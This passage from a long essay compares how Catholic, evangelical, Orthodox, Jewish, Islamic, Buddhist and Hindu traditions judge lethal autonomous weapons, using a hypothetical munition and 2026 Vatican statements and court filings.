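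The diplomats asked for an immediate moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. They also asked states to ban any such weapon that targets people or is likely to kill or injure them by accident. This wording does not clearly cover a drone that hunts tanks, because the drone targets vehicles and the deaths of their crews are hardly accidental. The Holy See would need clearer wording to forbid that drone as well. RIIAL's summary also mentions uses of AI that the Holy See still welcomes, such as early-warning systems and monitoring of arms-control agreements.

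InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) notes that the paper leaves aside the dispute over just war theory and does not discuss whether armed defence is lawful. It asks only that the decision to take a life stay with a person who can answer for it. The conference agreed to neither the moratorium nor the prohibition. Francesco Vignarca, campaign coordinator for an Italian disarmament network, said in Avvenire's *A Ginevra un'Intesa di facciata sui killer robot* (2026) that the result was irresponsible and went against what Leo had hoped for.

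### How often the popes appeal to God's authority

The agency argument appears in all of these texts. No pope or Vatican office makes the full authority argument when writing about weapons, though two of the texts contain a phrase that could be part of it.

| Text | God's authority over life | Conscience, judgement or responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Francis to the G7, June 2024 | Not used | Machines choose, but only people decide |
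| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Mentions the sanctity of life | Weapons lack moral judgement |
| Leo's peace message, December 2025 | Not used in the passage on AI weapons | Leaders shirk responsibility |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* 197–200, May 2026 | Mentions the sanctity of life once | Conscience, responsibility and recognition of the other person |
| Leo's address, 30 October 2026 | None reported | Responsible human oversight; people become data |
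| Working paper, November 2026 | None reported | Machines calculate, but people judge |

In sections 197 to 200, Leo uses "responsibility" or "responsible" five times and never mentions God, which is striking for a papal letter. He mentions the sanctity of life in a sentence about strict ethical constraints, with a footnote to *Antiqua et Nova*, but draws no conclusion from it. If the Jesuit scholar Keenan is right that the phrase began as a way of talking about God's dominion, it retains a trace of the authority argument, but Leo's case would be no weaker without the phrase.

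Leo says more about God in the rest of the chapter. He frames it with the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of people who set out to build a tower to the heavens, and warns against relying on power and pride. He uses the story against the arms race and the struggle between great powers, and does not apply it to the delegation of killing. A preacher could easily turn it into the authority argument by describing the munition as another attempt to seize what belongs to God.

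The audience probably explains part of this. Diplomats from officially secular or non-Christian states have no reason to accept a premise about God's dominion, and Leo wrote that he wanted a dialogue with "all men and women of our time". But Catholics writing mainly for other Catholics do much the same. The American bishops come nearest to the authority argument in USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). They write that judgements over life and death must stay bound to living consciences, then quote Psalm 115:16, in which God keeps the heavens and gives the earth to "the children of Adam". They don't go on to argue that God gave authority to human beings and not to their machines, though the verse could be read that way, and the psalm is about the earth, not a power to kill. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, objects to a machine's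 holding "the power to kill", but the reason given is that it has no conscience and no understanding of human dignity.

### Fourteen scholars in an American court

The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's AI models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight. The department then issued a notice against the company under a procurement law, and in March 2026 Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the notice and suspend it in the meantime. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic, stressing that they spoke for themselves and not for the Church.

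Their main argument, which they call authoritative, is that each act in a just war needs its own human judgement. They add reasons that they consider less authoritative and that people outside the Church could share. They write that autonomous weapons obscure who has acted, speed up military decisions until no person can take part in them, and bypass the careful practical judgement that decisions about life and death deserve.

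The scholars based their case mainly on just war theory, which Leo called "outdated" two months later. Their main argument still holds if he meant only to condemn abuse of the theory, as some scholars think. If he meant that the theory itself should be abandoned, they would have to rely on their secondary reasons, which are close to his own.

The scholars also agree with Anthropic's narrower claim that current AI is too unreliable for the job. They contrast it with the self-driving cars made by Waymo, which holds itself to a standard of "demonstrably safe AI". This claim was probably more useful to the judges, who could accept it without taking a view on Catholic ethics. But it is about AI in 2026, and better engineering could make it false without affecting the argument from human judgement.

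Anthropic was still fighting the US military in court in late May, when Leo presented his encyclical with a co-founder of the company among the AI experts beside him, according to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026). Anthropic was challenging the department's notice, and judges can decide whether that notice was lawful without addressing the scholars' main argument about whether an autonomous weapon can ever be just.

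### Southern Baptists, the World Council and the Orthodox

American evangelicals have come closer than Rome to an official version of the authority argument. In April 2019 the public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Dozens of evangelical leaders, not all of them Baptists, signed it. In the opening article they deny that anyone should use technology to usurp the dominion and stewardship "entrusted solely to humanity by God". In a later article they write that God will judge only human beings, for what they do and for what their tools do.

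The authority argument depends on the word "solely". A believer who wants to rule out even a future machine with good judgement must show that God gave the power to kill only to human beings. The signers assert this without proving it, and they are writing about dominion in general. In Genesis 1, God gives human beings dominion over fish, birds and other animals, not over one another, so a right to kill people would have to come from somewhere else. In their article on war, the signers cite Romans 13:4, where Paul writes about the ruler's sword, but he does not say there that only a human being may wield it.

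Their practical conclusion is surprisingly mild. They think AI may reduce the loss of life in war and protect noncombatants better. They require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables, and they hold people fully responsible for whatever the systems do. Because review can come afterwards, an army that launched the munition over the farmland and studied the recording the next morning could claim to have complied. Leo says less about God's authority in his passage on weapons, but he forbids much more.

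The World Council of Churches, which brings together some 350 churches, has supported the campaign for a ban. Its members would find it hard to agree on the authority argument, because many of its Mennonites, Quakers and Brethren deny that God has commissioned any Christian to kill, while most of its Lutherans and Anglicans accept that rulers may use lethal force. Pacifists and just war theorists can still agree that a machine has no conscience, even if they disagree about whether the soldier it replaces had any right to shoot.

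Many Orthodox churches belong to the World Council too, but they have said much less about autonomous weapons in their own name. They also think about killing in war differently. *For the Life of the World*, a statement of social teaching that theologians wrote for the Patriarchate of Constantinople in 2020, denies that the Orthodox Church ever developed a just war theory. The church had instead an older rule from Basil of Caesarea. In the fourth century, he noted that earlier Christians had not counted killing in war as murder, but he suggested that soldiers who had killed should stay away from communion for three years because their hands were not clean.

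An Orthodox objector could base a different version of the agency argument on Basil's rule. If killing leaves a stain even when it is permitted, somebody has to repent of it. The munition cannot repent, and the commander in her meeting about fuel may not know she has anything to repent of. Basil never considered such a case, and a defender of such weapons could answer that she should repent of whatever her weapon did. But an archer on a city wall didn't always know whom he had hit either, so the objection may be less specific to machines than it first appears.

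### Christians who accept the weapons

Clint Hinote, a retired Air Force general, defends the weapons on the ground that people cannot give free will to a machine. He and Leo both call the munition a tool and think that people remain responsible for what it does. Hinote thinks this is enough to justify the weapons, because a tool has taken nothing from the people who use it. Leo argues that because a tool has no conscience, nobody may leave a lethal decision to it.

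Other Christian defenders argue that these weapons could save lives. The Southern Baptists' statement lists love of neighbour among the principles that should govern AI in war, and that principle seems to favour using a more precise weapon if it spares civilians. Jason Thacker, who helped lead the work on the statement, wanted the United States to keep developing AI for its defence. A Christian ruler who refused to do so might leave her people exposed to a less scrupulous enemy, and Paul includes protecting them among a ruler's duties. This argument needs evidence that the weapons would spare lives. It also leaves open whether the country needs weapons that select human targets, or only ones that stop missiles and drones.

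Some trust the people who would write the rules. In 2023 Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force answered a question about autonomous warfare by saying that America is a "Judeo-Christian society" with a moral compass, which he thought some of its adversaries lacked. This might be a reason to expect the commander to choose her target profile with care, but the munition would still have no moral judgment of its own. A Christian who believes in original sin, the doctrine that all people are inclined to do wrong, also has grounds to distrust a nation's claims about its own virtue.

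A Christian can support military AI without defending a weapon that picks its own human targets. In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes two parts of his identity as being on opposite sides of a "moral and spiritual battlefield". Pope Leo also leaves room for AI that protects civilians.

Hinote and Leo disagree about whether the commander can make her judgment in advance. Before the launch, she can consult her conscience and accept responsibility for whatever follows. It is much harder to see how she could recognise the man in the orchard as a person, since she does not know he exists. Hinote could reply that she can bear in mind that anyone the munition kills will be somebody's son, much as a decent legislator thinks of the people a law will affect. Leo does not say whether this general recognition is enough. His remark about seeing a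 human face suggests he wants more, but if he required it, he would have to condemn most artillery too.

The two men could probably agree about the attack on the three men with the mortar. The commander watched them carry it into the barn, judged that they were about to fire on the town, and sent the munition there within a minute. She knew whom she was attacking and why, and the software only had to find the barn.

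## How do Jewish and Islamic law judge a killing done through a machine?

Rabbis and Muslim jurists have argued for centuries about who is guilty when someone uses a flood, a dog or a child to kill. Some of their cases resemble the munition over the farmland more closely than anything in Augustine or Aquinas. Neither Judaism nor Islam has a pope, so a ruling binds only people who accept the scholar or council that issued it. Most of the old rules concern who is responsible for a wrongful death, and few settle whether the commander may send the munition.

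### Courts, wars and pursuers in halakha

Halakha, Jewish religious law, draws largely on the Talmud, a record of rabbinic debate that follows the order of an older code, the Mishnah. Under the Mishnah, only a court of twenty-three judges may try a capital case (Sanhedrin 1:4). Deuteronomy requires two witnesses, and the rabbis also required that someone had warned the offender just before the crime. Daniel Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, calls these standards of evidence "largely unfeasible". A court of twenty-three also tries an ox that has killed a person. Rabbi Eliezer would have let people kill a dangerous wolf or lion without a trial, but Rabbi Akiva required twenty-three judges for these animals too, and his view became law.

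A king needs the approval of a larger court, of seventy-one members, before he starts a discretionary war, such as one to extend his borders (Sanhedrin 1:5). Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, let the king begin a commanded war without asking the court, and he counted defence against an attacker as commanded. Neither court sits today, so modern rabbis argue mostly about defence. The commander protecting her town has little difficulty justifying the fight, but permission to fight does not settle whom she may kill or how.

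Under the law of the pursuer, anyone who sees a person chasing another to kill him must stop the pursuer, and may kill him without a court's approval if nothing less will stop him (Sanhedrin 73a–74a). Maimonides wrote that a defender who kills when he could have stopped the pursuer by wounding him is a murderer, although no court may execute him. Aquinas reserved intentional killing for people in public office, whereas the permission in the law of the pursuer depends on the emergency and on the defender's judgement of it.

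Nevins uses the limit on force as a reason to keep machines from choosing human targets. The munition does badly by this standard because it cannot wound a man or wait to see what he does, and a man walking through an orchard with a rifle may not be about to kill anyone. But some rabbis think war has its own permission to kill, broader than the one in the law of the pursuer, since soldiers attack enemies who are asleep. If they are right, the law of the pursuer restricts the commander less than Nevins supposes.

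### "There is no agent for a transgression"

In ordinary matters, "a person's agent is like him" (Kiddushin 41b), so a man can give tithes or even betroth a wife through an agent. The rabbis derived this rule from the commandment in Exodus that the whole community slaughter the Passover lamb, although only one person holds the knife.

The principle does not apply to wrongdoing. If one man sends another to commit murder, the murderer cannot say that he was only an agent, because he should have obeyed God instead of the sender (Kiddushin 42b). The rabbis therefore held the killer responsible for a wrongful killing, unlike Aquinas, who attributed a killing under orders to the person whose authority lay behind it. But they did not think the sender innocent. On the next page of the Talmud, Shammai the Elder holds him liable, and one explanation given there is that everyone agrees he must answer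 to heaven and the dispute is only about how severe his punishment will be.

If this rule applied to the munition, the machine would be blamed instead of the commander. Two rabbis limited the rule in ways that prevent this (Bava Metzia 10b). Ravina applied it only to agents whom the law itself binds, and Rav Sama only to agents who can refuse. They were discussing a courtyard, which in Jewish law can acquire things for its owner and so might acquire something that belongs to a neighbour. Because a courtyard has no duties and no choice, its owner is liable. Nevins, who thinks it would be absurd to whip a self-driving car for murder, puts today's machines in the same class and concludes that liability stays with the person who sent them.

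The courtyard case concerns theft, so it does not show that a court could execute the sender for murder. Maimonides discusses a closer case. He writes that someone who hires a killer, or who ties a man up and leaves him in front of a lion, has shed blood and deserves death from God. An ordinary court may not execute him, but a king may. On that precedent, a commander who knowingly sent the munition to kill an innocent man would be guilty of bloodshed, and the state could punish her.

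A machine that could refuse orders would meet Rav Sama's condition, but it would meet Ravina's only if God's law also bound it. The editors of the Talmud concluded that the two rabbis agreed in practice. As Nevins reads them, an agent is to blame only if it can both refuse the mission and be held accountable for doing wrong.

Nevins also discusses a rule about how far Jews may walk on the Sabbath. They can extend the limit by having food placed at a chosen spot beforehand, and an elephant or a monkey may carry the food if a qualified person is waiting to receive it (Eruvin 31b). Nevins infers that a non-human may do the middle part of a religious task if a person bound by the law begins and completes it. Applied to weapons, this would permit software that finds a target and leaves the shot to an operator, but it would rule out the munition. Nevins does not apply it that way, and the comparison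 is weak because the rabbis were asking whether a ritual act was valid, and a killing does not have to be valid to take effect.

### Floods, dogs and goring oxen

The rules on indirect causes can release the sender. Suppose a man ties up his enemy and lets water loose on him. If the first rush drowns the victim, the man is guilty of murder, as if he had shot an arrow. If the water reaches the victim only after running on by itself, which the rabbis call a "second force", he has caused the death indirectly, by *grama* (Sanhedrin 77b). The Mishnah also exempts a person from execution if he sets a dog or a snake on someone (Sanhedrin 9:1). In the law of damages, a court cannot enforce payment for property harmed by *grama*, but a person does owe payment for *garmei*, a closer kind of causing that generally requires the damage to be direct, immediate and certain.

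The munition was much like an arrow when the commander sent it at the barn where three men had just taken a mortar, but more like the second force of the water, or the dog, when it searched for seventy minutes and found a man she had never heard of. So the more a weapon does on its own, the weaker the legal case against its sender. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, reasoned this way about self-driving cars and largely exempted the passengers from liability.

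Nevins translates a passage in which Aharon Lichtenstein, a leading Orthodox rabbi who died in 2015, imagined a learned and brilliant thief who used such reasoning to commit a perfect robbery by indirect means. Lichtenstein asked whether a delay, or the independence of an advanced system, should separate a person from what he has done, and he urged the leading authorities to use their power to close the loophole. Secular writers call the same problem a responsibility gap, but here it arises from the rules of a court, and the sender may still be guilty before God.

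A judge could also deny that the munition resembles a dog. The medieval rabbi Nahmanides distinguished an ox under the yoke, which is like a tool in a craftsman's hand, from a loaded donkey, which walks of its own accord. He was explaining why ploughing with an animal on the Sabbath is worse than driving one. Although the munition is like the donkey in that the commander does not steer it, a donkey would wander about without a driver, while the munition would never have hunted anyone if she had left it in its box.

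Exodus 21 says that if an ox gores someone to death, the people must stone it, and its owner normally goes free. If the owner had been warned that the ox was known to gore but did not guard it, he deserves death too, though he may pay a ransom instead. The rabbis took this to mean that a court could demand only the ransom. They also made the owner pay half the damage when an ox with no history of goring gores another animal, and all of it when the ox has such a history.

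Even on its first flight, a munition built to kill people is like an ox already known to be dangerous, because the army should expect it to kill. The law of the ox would therefore make the army pay even if the rules on indirect causes excused the commander from murder. But that law treats the owner as careless, and the commander sent the munition on purpose. The law fits better if the munition mistakes a farmer carrying a hoe for a target and kills him after earlier models made the same mistake.

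These rules determine who must pay or be punished for a wrongful death. None of them forbids her to use the munition against a man she may lawfully kill, so a Jewish objection to the weapon itself must rest on other grounds.

### Nevins's ruling and Berman's doubts

Nevins wrote his responsum, a formal answer to a legal question, for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, which approved it by 18 votes to none in June 2019. Orthodox Jews do not recognise the committee's authority. He rules that autonomous weapons "must not use lethal force against humans without human direction", but he accepts systems that attack missiles and other objects. He cites Jewish law's caution about evidence and the danger that commanders will use weapons for which nobody holds them personally responsible. That danger is hard to reconcile with his courtyard argument, under which the sender is liable. It makes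 more sense under the rules on indirect causes.

In his closing summary, Nevins writes that only humans have "the right and the responsibility" to make life and death decisions. He denies that machines are moral agents because they have no sense of self, mortality, responsibility or guilt, which are reasons that belong to the agency argument. The word "right" sounds like the authority argument, but he does not derive an exclusive right from any text.

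Nadav Berman's *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) examines the halakhic and moral status of offensive autonomous weapons. Berman, an Israeli scholar and former tank commander, is not a pacifist and says he is not issuing a ruling. He sets aside static defensive weapons, which he considers permissible and even obligatory. He includes landmines among them, which is odd because a landmine also kills without anyone judging the person it kills.

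Berman begins with Genesis 9:6, which requires a human being to shed the murderer's blood, and Deuteronomy 17, which requires the witnesses to strike first. He adds that Jewish law requires a human being to slaughter animals for food, and argues that it can hardly require less when human lives are at stake. This comparison supports his case less than he wants, because the rabbis accepted meat slaughtered by a knife on a water-driven wheel if the cut came from the first force that a person released (Hullin 16a). They used the same test in the case of the drowned man, and by analogy the strike on the barn would pass it.

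Berman's most original evidence comes from two stories about kings. In 1 Samuel 22, King Saul orders his guards to kill the priests of Nob, whom he suspects of helping his rival David. The guards refuse, so Saul turns to Doeg the Edomite, who kills eighty-five priests. Berman concludes that a moral agent must be able to refuse, and he doubts that anyone could program a weapon to do that, or that an army seeking obedience would want to. The guards' refusal saved no one, but Saul still had to find one man willing to kill. A ruler with a thousand munitions might need almost nobody, and Berman worries that such a ruler could turn them on his own citizens.

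In the second story, David wants the wife of Uriah, one of his soldiers. He has his general put Uriah where the fighting is fiercest and then pull the other men back, so that the enemy kills him. The prophet Nathan tells David that he has killed Uriah with the sword of the Ammonites. Shammai used this verse to make the sender liable, and Berman uses it to argue that distance from the battlefield does not excuse the person who set events in motion. The story is a strong answer to a commander who blames her software, but a weaker objection to machines in particular, because David hid his murder by acting through other people.

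Berman also appeals to the ban on idolatry, which he understands as a warning against treating made things as persons and persons as things. He concludes that "serious doubts" surround the use of these weapons. He proposes that at least two soldiers be present whenever an army uses an offensive unmanned aircraft. This resembles the rule of two witnesses, and armies could adopt it without settling the philosophical questions.

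Berman found almost no rabbinic writing on the subject apart from Nevins's responsum. He notes that one Israeli rabbi, Michael Avraham, endorses the weapons. Other Jewish writers have since objected, mostly on general ethical grounds that a secular reader could accept. Sapir's *Jewish Ethics in an Age of Autonomous Warfare* imagines a drone system that weighs a strike's likely success against civilian deaths and public outrage. The essay says the system might make better decisions than political leaders, yet calls broad use of such systems "a terrible moral mistake". *Autonomous Weapons Systems for Policing* (2025) objects that a machine which cannot recognise a person's worth treats him as an object when it kills him. The Jewish men's organisation FJMC calls the weapons "not so much immoral as amoral" and asks for human oversight.

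### The duty to save life

*Pikuach nefesh*, the duty to save a life, overrides almost every other commandment, including the Sabbath. The commander's alternative to the munition was to send eight soldiers into the farmland. If the munition would spare their lives, a rabbi might say that she must use it. Nevins reports that his colleague Yoni Brafman made a similar suggestion, that using autonomous systems might be "arguably mandatory" if they came to act with greater moral consistency than humans do.

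The duty to save life does not permit murder. In the Talmud, a man tells the rabbi Rava that the lord of his town has ordered him to kill someone or be killed. Rava answers that he must let himself be killed, and asks why he thinks his own blood is redder than the other man's (Pesahim 25b). The commander therefore may not have a farmer killed to protect her soldiers. But Rava's case is about deliberate killing, and rabbis disagree about how much risk an army may impose on bystanders it does not mean to harm.

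Against real attackers, the case for the weapon under pikuach nefesh is strongest when a person would react too slowly. A system that shoots down a rocket in the few seconds before it lands saves lives and need not kill anyone. In his passage on cars, Nevins wants machines to consult humans about life and death "unless the delay required for such consultation will imperil human life". If the same exception applied to weapons, it could leave his ruling with little effect, since a commander can nearly always say that waiting would endanger lives. In his passage on weapons, he suggests keeping operators on duty around the clock instead.

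### Killing "by right" in the Qur'an

Muslims distinguish God's law from fiqh, the jurists' fallible interpretation of it. Qur'an 17:33 forbids killing a person whom God has made inviolable "except by right". It adds that God has given authority to the heir of anyone wrongfully killed, who must not go too far in killing. This grant of authority is clearer than the one in Genesis 9, because it specifies who holds it and sets a limit. In Qur'an 5:32, God tells the Children of Israel that killing a person, except for murder or for spreading corruption in the land, is like killing all mankind, and that saving a life is like saving all mankind. The Mishnah contains a very similar saying (Sanhedrin 4:5).

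According to ICRC's *Islamic law and the right to life in armed conflict* (2026), jurists count life among five goods the law exists to protect, along with religion, intellect, property and lineage. They have generally understood "by right" to cover retaliation for murder, punishment for a few other crimes, defence against an attacker, and lawful war. They disagree about the details. For instance, the classical schools prescribed death for apostasy, which many modern scholars reject.

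Under Islamic law, a murdered man's heirs may demand the killer's death, accept compensation or forgive him, but a judge must first establish his guilt. In war, the ruler normally gives the order, though most jurists let inhabitants fight an invader without waiting for that order. Many Shi'i jurists held that only the Imam could order an offensive war. Twelver Shi'a believe that he has been in hiding for more than a thousand years, so only defensive war remained. *Does Islamic Law Treat Cyber Warfare Accountability Differently?*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy think tank, describes three classical roles: the ruler starts a war, the fighter acts within limits and the judge assesses what was done. On most of these views, the commander has authority to defend her town.

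Two older rules bear on whether the commander may be absent from the killing. Jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four Sunni schools, let an heir have a deputy carry out retaliation only if the heir is present. In the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century manual, al-Marghinani explains that an absent heir might have forgiven the killer. The commander, in her meeting about fuel, could not have relented either. But this rule concerns a private right after a trial, and no jurist required a general to watch every death in battle. Under the second rule, which does concern battle, an ordinary Muslim soldier could grant safe conduct (*aman*) to an enemy who asked for it, and the rest of the army had to respect his word. If the man in the orchard had called out for mercy, the munition could not have granted him safe conduct.

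### Fighters, catapults and fire

The Prophet Muhammad forbade his armies to kill women and children, and Qur'an 2:190 tells believers to fight those who fight them. Many jurists extended the protection to monks, the very old and farm labourers. Jurists disagreed about why these people were protected. Most held that a man becomes a lawful target because he fights, but some Shafi'i jurists thought that unbelief was enough for adult men. On the majority view, someone has to establish that a man in an orchard is a fighter before attacking him, and a rifle in his hands is good evidence but not proof.

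Yet the jurists also let armies use catapults against a fortress with women and children inside, as long as the crew did not aim at the women and children. According to tradition, the Prophet used a catapult at the siege of Ta'if. A catapult crew could not see whom its stones would hit. The duty to distinguish fighters from others therefore doesn't require a person to look at each target.

Middle East Forum's *Can Strategy Make a Weapon Halal?* argues that classical jurists regulated conduct and never classed weapons as lawful or unlawful. This is broadly right, but a report about the Prophet complicates it. He told a party of soldiers to burn two men if they caught them. Before they left, he told them to kill the men some other way, because only God punishes with fire. The soldiers were still allowed to kill the men, but killing by fire was reserved to God. The authority argument needs a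 rule with the same structure that reserves the choice of a target to human beings. No comparable text provides one. This report is only about fire, and jurists disagreed even about how far it limited fire in war.

### Direct killers and indirect causes

In Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh), a direct killer is liable for a death before anyone who caused it indirectly. The *Majalla*, a nineteenth-century Ottoman code based on Hanafi law, gives the example of a man who digs a pit in the road and another who throws an animal into it. The thrower pays for the animal, not the digger. This resembles the Jewish rule that there is no agent for a transgression, and it raises the same difficulty, since a munition cannot pay compensation.

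Ibn Qudama, a Muslim jurist of the Hanbali school who died in 1223, held that someone who orders a madman or a small child to kill is the killer, because the person he used was only an instrument. A munition understands even less than a small child, so by Ibn Qudama's reasoning a commander who sent one to murder someone would be liable to retaliation. Hanafi jurists would probably treat the commander more leniently if they classed the death as indirect, because they require compensation for indirect killing but do not allow retaliation. The other schools allow retaliation for some deliberate indirect killings, such as getting someone executed through false testimony.

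A defender of the munition could find a better precedent in hunting. Qur'an 5:4 allows Muslims to eat what trained hunting animals catch for them. Jurists treat a hunting dog as the hunter's instrument, provided that he sent it. They disagreed about a dog that is sent after one animal and brings down another. According to al-Marghinani, the Hanafis allowed the meat, but Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, did not, because nobody had sent the dog after that animal. This closely resembles the disagreement over whether the commander decided on the death of the man in the orchard. But God has given people game to eat, so a hunter needs no reason to prefer one deer to another, whereas a human life is inviolable until someone can show a right to take it.

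### What Muslim writers say about the weapons

Writing in a Pakistani journal, Muhammad and Rahmani argue that attacks by autonomous weapons are incompatible with both international and Islamic law. They write that the rules of war presuppose a human decision-maker who can judge the context and answer for the result, and that a machine lacks the legal capacity (*ahliyya*) that Islamic law requires. This is the agency argument in legal terms. One reply to the point about capacity is that Ibn Qudama's madman also lacks full capacity, which is why the law holds the person who sent him responsible. A weapon's lack of capacity is therefore an objection only if the weapon is the one acting.

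*Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas* (2026) finds that traditional jurisprudence has no precedent for a non-human actor that simulates human thought without consciousness or accountability, and that no thorough Islamic treatment of autonomous warfare exists. The first claim is true of the machine as a whole, but the cases of the child and the dog address much of the same problem. The second is harder to dispute. In *Islamic Laws of War and International Humanitarian Law* (Muhammadin, 2020), an Indonesian law lecturer describes a large classical literature on war and thinks today's jurists have a great deal of "homework" to do on it.

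Few official bodies have taken up the question. *Manufacturing of fully autonomous weapons and their use in the war* (2025), by Mufti Ghulam Majid, examines the weapons under Islamic law. Majid is a senior research officer at the Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises Pakistan's parliament, but his article is not a ruling by the council. The World Council of Churches hosted Raza Shah Khan, who runs a Pakistani peace organisation, at an interfaith event in Geneva. He said that the weapons cannot understand the value of life and called for a binding treaty, but he spoke as a campaigner and cited no school of law.

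Muslim-majority states also disagree about autonomous weapons. Pakistan was among the first countries to call for a ban, in 2013, while Turkey's delegate in Geneva defended autonomous functions that a human has authorised beforehand. Both governments argued mainly in terms of international law.

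## Does the objection still hold if God is left out?

Buddhists don't believe in a creator who alone has the right to end a human life, yet their teachers forbid killing as firmly as popes and rabbis do. Hindus have many accounts of God, but their best-known discussion of killing in war is mostly about a warrior's duty. Secular philosophers have also made several arguments against autonomous weapons without mentioning God. If any of these objections works, the case against the munition over the farmland doesn't need the premise that life belongs to God.

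### Killing as a state of mind

Lay Buddhists undertake not to kill living beings, and a monk who intentionally kills a person must leave the order. The reason has to do with karma, the principle that intentional acts have consequences for the person who does them, in this life or a later one. Gethin's *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion* examines old commentaries from the Theravada school, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. The commentators define killing as an intention to kill that leads someone to end a life by acting or speaking. A complete act of killing has five components: a living being, the killer's awareness that it is one, the thought of killing it, an action, and the resulting death. The commentators also list six means of killing, including giving orders and setting stationary devices.

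The monastic code contains a case very similar to that of the munition. A monk digs a pitfall, intending that whatever falls into it should die. If an animal dies, he commits a lesser offence. If a human being dies, he must leave the order, even though he had no particular person in mind. The commander likewise intended the death of any armed adult who crossed the farmland. By this reasoning, she killed the man in the orchard in the full sense. The software has no mind, so it forms no intention and acquires no karma.

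The commentators would judge the commander no less severely if she had shot the man herself. Gethin argues that in this tradition the intention to kill always comes from hate and delusion, and never from compassion. According to one commentary, the decisive intention is painful even when kings smile as they order a thief's execution. A monk who pities a condemned man and asks the executioner to kill him with a single blow must leave the monastic order. On this view nobody has the authority to kill, so the commander has none to pass to a machine.

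Few Buddhists conclude that armies must disband. ICRC's *Buddhist Guidance Support for Contemporary Armed Forces* (2026) notes that the Buddha neither condoned nor condemned war and did not encourage soldiers to leave their profession, though he did condemn the weapons trade. By that standard, an engineer who builds a munition for sale would have a worse livelihood than the commander who launches it. Some Buddhist writers have offered guidance for cases where killing seems almost unavoidable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*. In a well-known story from the later Mahayana tradition, a ship's captain learns that a robber plans to murder five hundred merchants on board. He kills the robber, partly to save him from going to hell, and accepts that he may go there himself for the killing.

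A specifically Buddhist objection to the munition could start from Gethin's claim that nobody can feel compassion and intend to kill at the same moment. A soldier who sees a frightened man may feel compassion and not kill him, and the munition removes that chance. The old commentators also held that a monk who regrets digging a pitfall must fill it in so thoroughly that nobody could be hurt even by stumbling there. Similarly, the commander can undo her act only while she can still recall the munition. This reasoning is therefore strongest against weapons that nobody can recall. It also applies to an artillery shell, but a shell is in the air for seconds and the munition for up to two hours.

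The fullest Buddhist statements on these weapons come from Soka Gakkai International, a lay movement that began in Japan and follows the thirteenth-century monk Nichiren. Kinoshita, who works for the movement, lists its key doctrines as the dignity, variability and interconnectedness of life. The movement's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that select and attack human targets. It relies on Daisaku Ikeda, the movement's late president, who warned in 2014 that robotic weapons kill with "no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse".

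Richard von Weizsäcker, who fought in the Second World War and later became president of Germany, wrote that he had assumed the enemy were not so different from himself, since the men on both sides worried chiefly about their own survival. Ikeda recalled this in 2019 and worried that once machines carry out the attacks, there may be no one who holds back because the enemy seem like themselves, or who later feels the remorse that moves former enemies to make peace.

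The worry about remorse resembles the Orthodox idea that someone must repent of every killing, but it adds a prediction about what happens after wars. The historical evidence for that prediction is mixed. Bomber crews in the Second World War rarely saw the people they killed, yet the countries that sent them made a lasting peace with Germany and Japan. The movement also asks governments that praise the weapons' precision whether they would accept an enemy using them against their own people. A government might well answer that it would rather an attack on its people came from a precise weapon than from a barrage.

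Soka Gakkai speaks only for its own members, and Bartles-Smith found that nobody had previously systematically studied Buddhist guidance on the conduct of war. The movement also says little that is specifically Buddhist when it addresses governments. Soka Gakkai International's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* refers to Buddhist principles and human dignity, but a secular arms-control organisation could have written almost all of the document, which discusses errors that nobody can trace, hasty escalation, biased data and the spread of weapons to armed groups.

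### Arjuna's duty

The Bhagavad Gita is a Hindu scripture within the Mahabharata, a Sanskrit epic about a war between cousins. Before the battle, the warrior prince Arjuna sees his relatives in the opposing army and does not want to fight. His charioteer Krishna, who is God in human form, tells him that a warrior has no greater purpose than to fight a righteous war, because that is the dharma, or duty, of his class. Krishna also tells him that no weapon can destroy the soul. Although Krishna is God, he does not argue that human lives are his and that Arjuna needs his permission to take them.

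Later in the poem, Krishna reveals himself as time, the destroyer of worlds. He says that he has already killed the enemy warriors and that Arjuna need only be his instrument. This sounds like Augustine's comparison of a soldier to a sword. But unlike a sword, Arjuna can choose. He spends most of the poem asking questions, and near the end Krishna tells him to think over what he has heard and then do as he wishes.

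Sreejith Sugunan, in an essay published by the ICRC, reads the Gita as both a call to fight and advice on how to fight. Krishna tells Arjuna to treat victory and defeat alike before he joins the battle, "and in this way you will not cause harm". The ideal warrior is free from rage, passion and fear. Krishna is asking a man who can feel anger to master it. The munition has nothing to master, so it only seems to fit this ideal better than any soldier. Sugunan also thinks the Gita calls for watchfulness on the battlefield to prevent needless harm, which the commander can't provide from her meeting about fuel. A careless commander might miss this and take Krishna's advice not to cling to the fruits of one's actions as permission to launch the munition and forget about it.

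The epics also contain more detailed rules, which Balkaran and Dorn (2022) describe in *Charting Hinduism’s rules of armed conflict*. Only the kshatriyas, the warrior class, may fight, which a modern reader could take to mean uniformed soldiers. Ambushes are forbidden, and warriors may fight only opponents of the same type. Taken literally, these rules forbid the munition, which belongs to no class and kills a man on foot from the air, but they also forbid bombers, submarines and much else that modern armies use. The heroes of the Mahabharata break the rules of fair fighting on Krishna's advice, which has led some readers to conclude that the end justifies the means.

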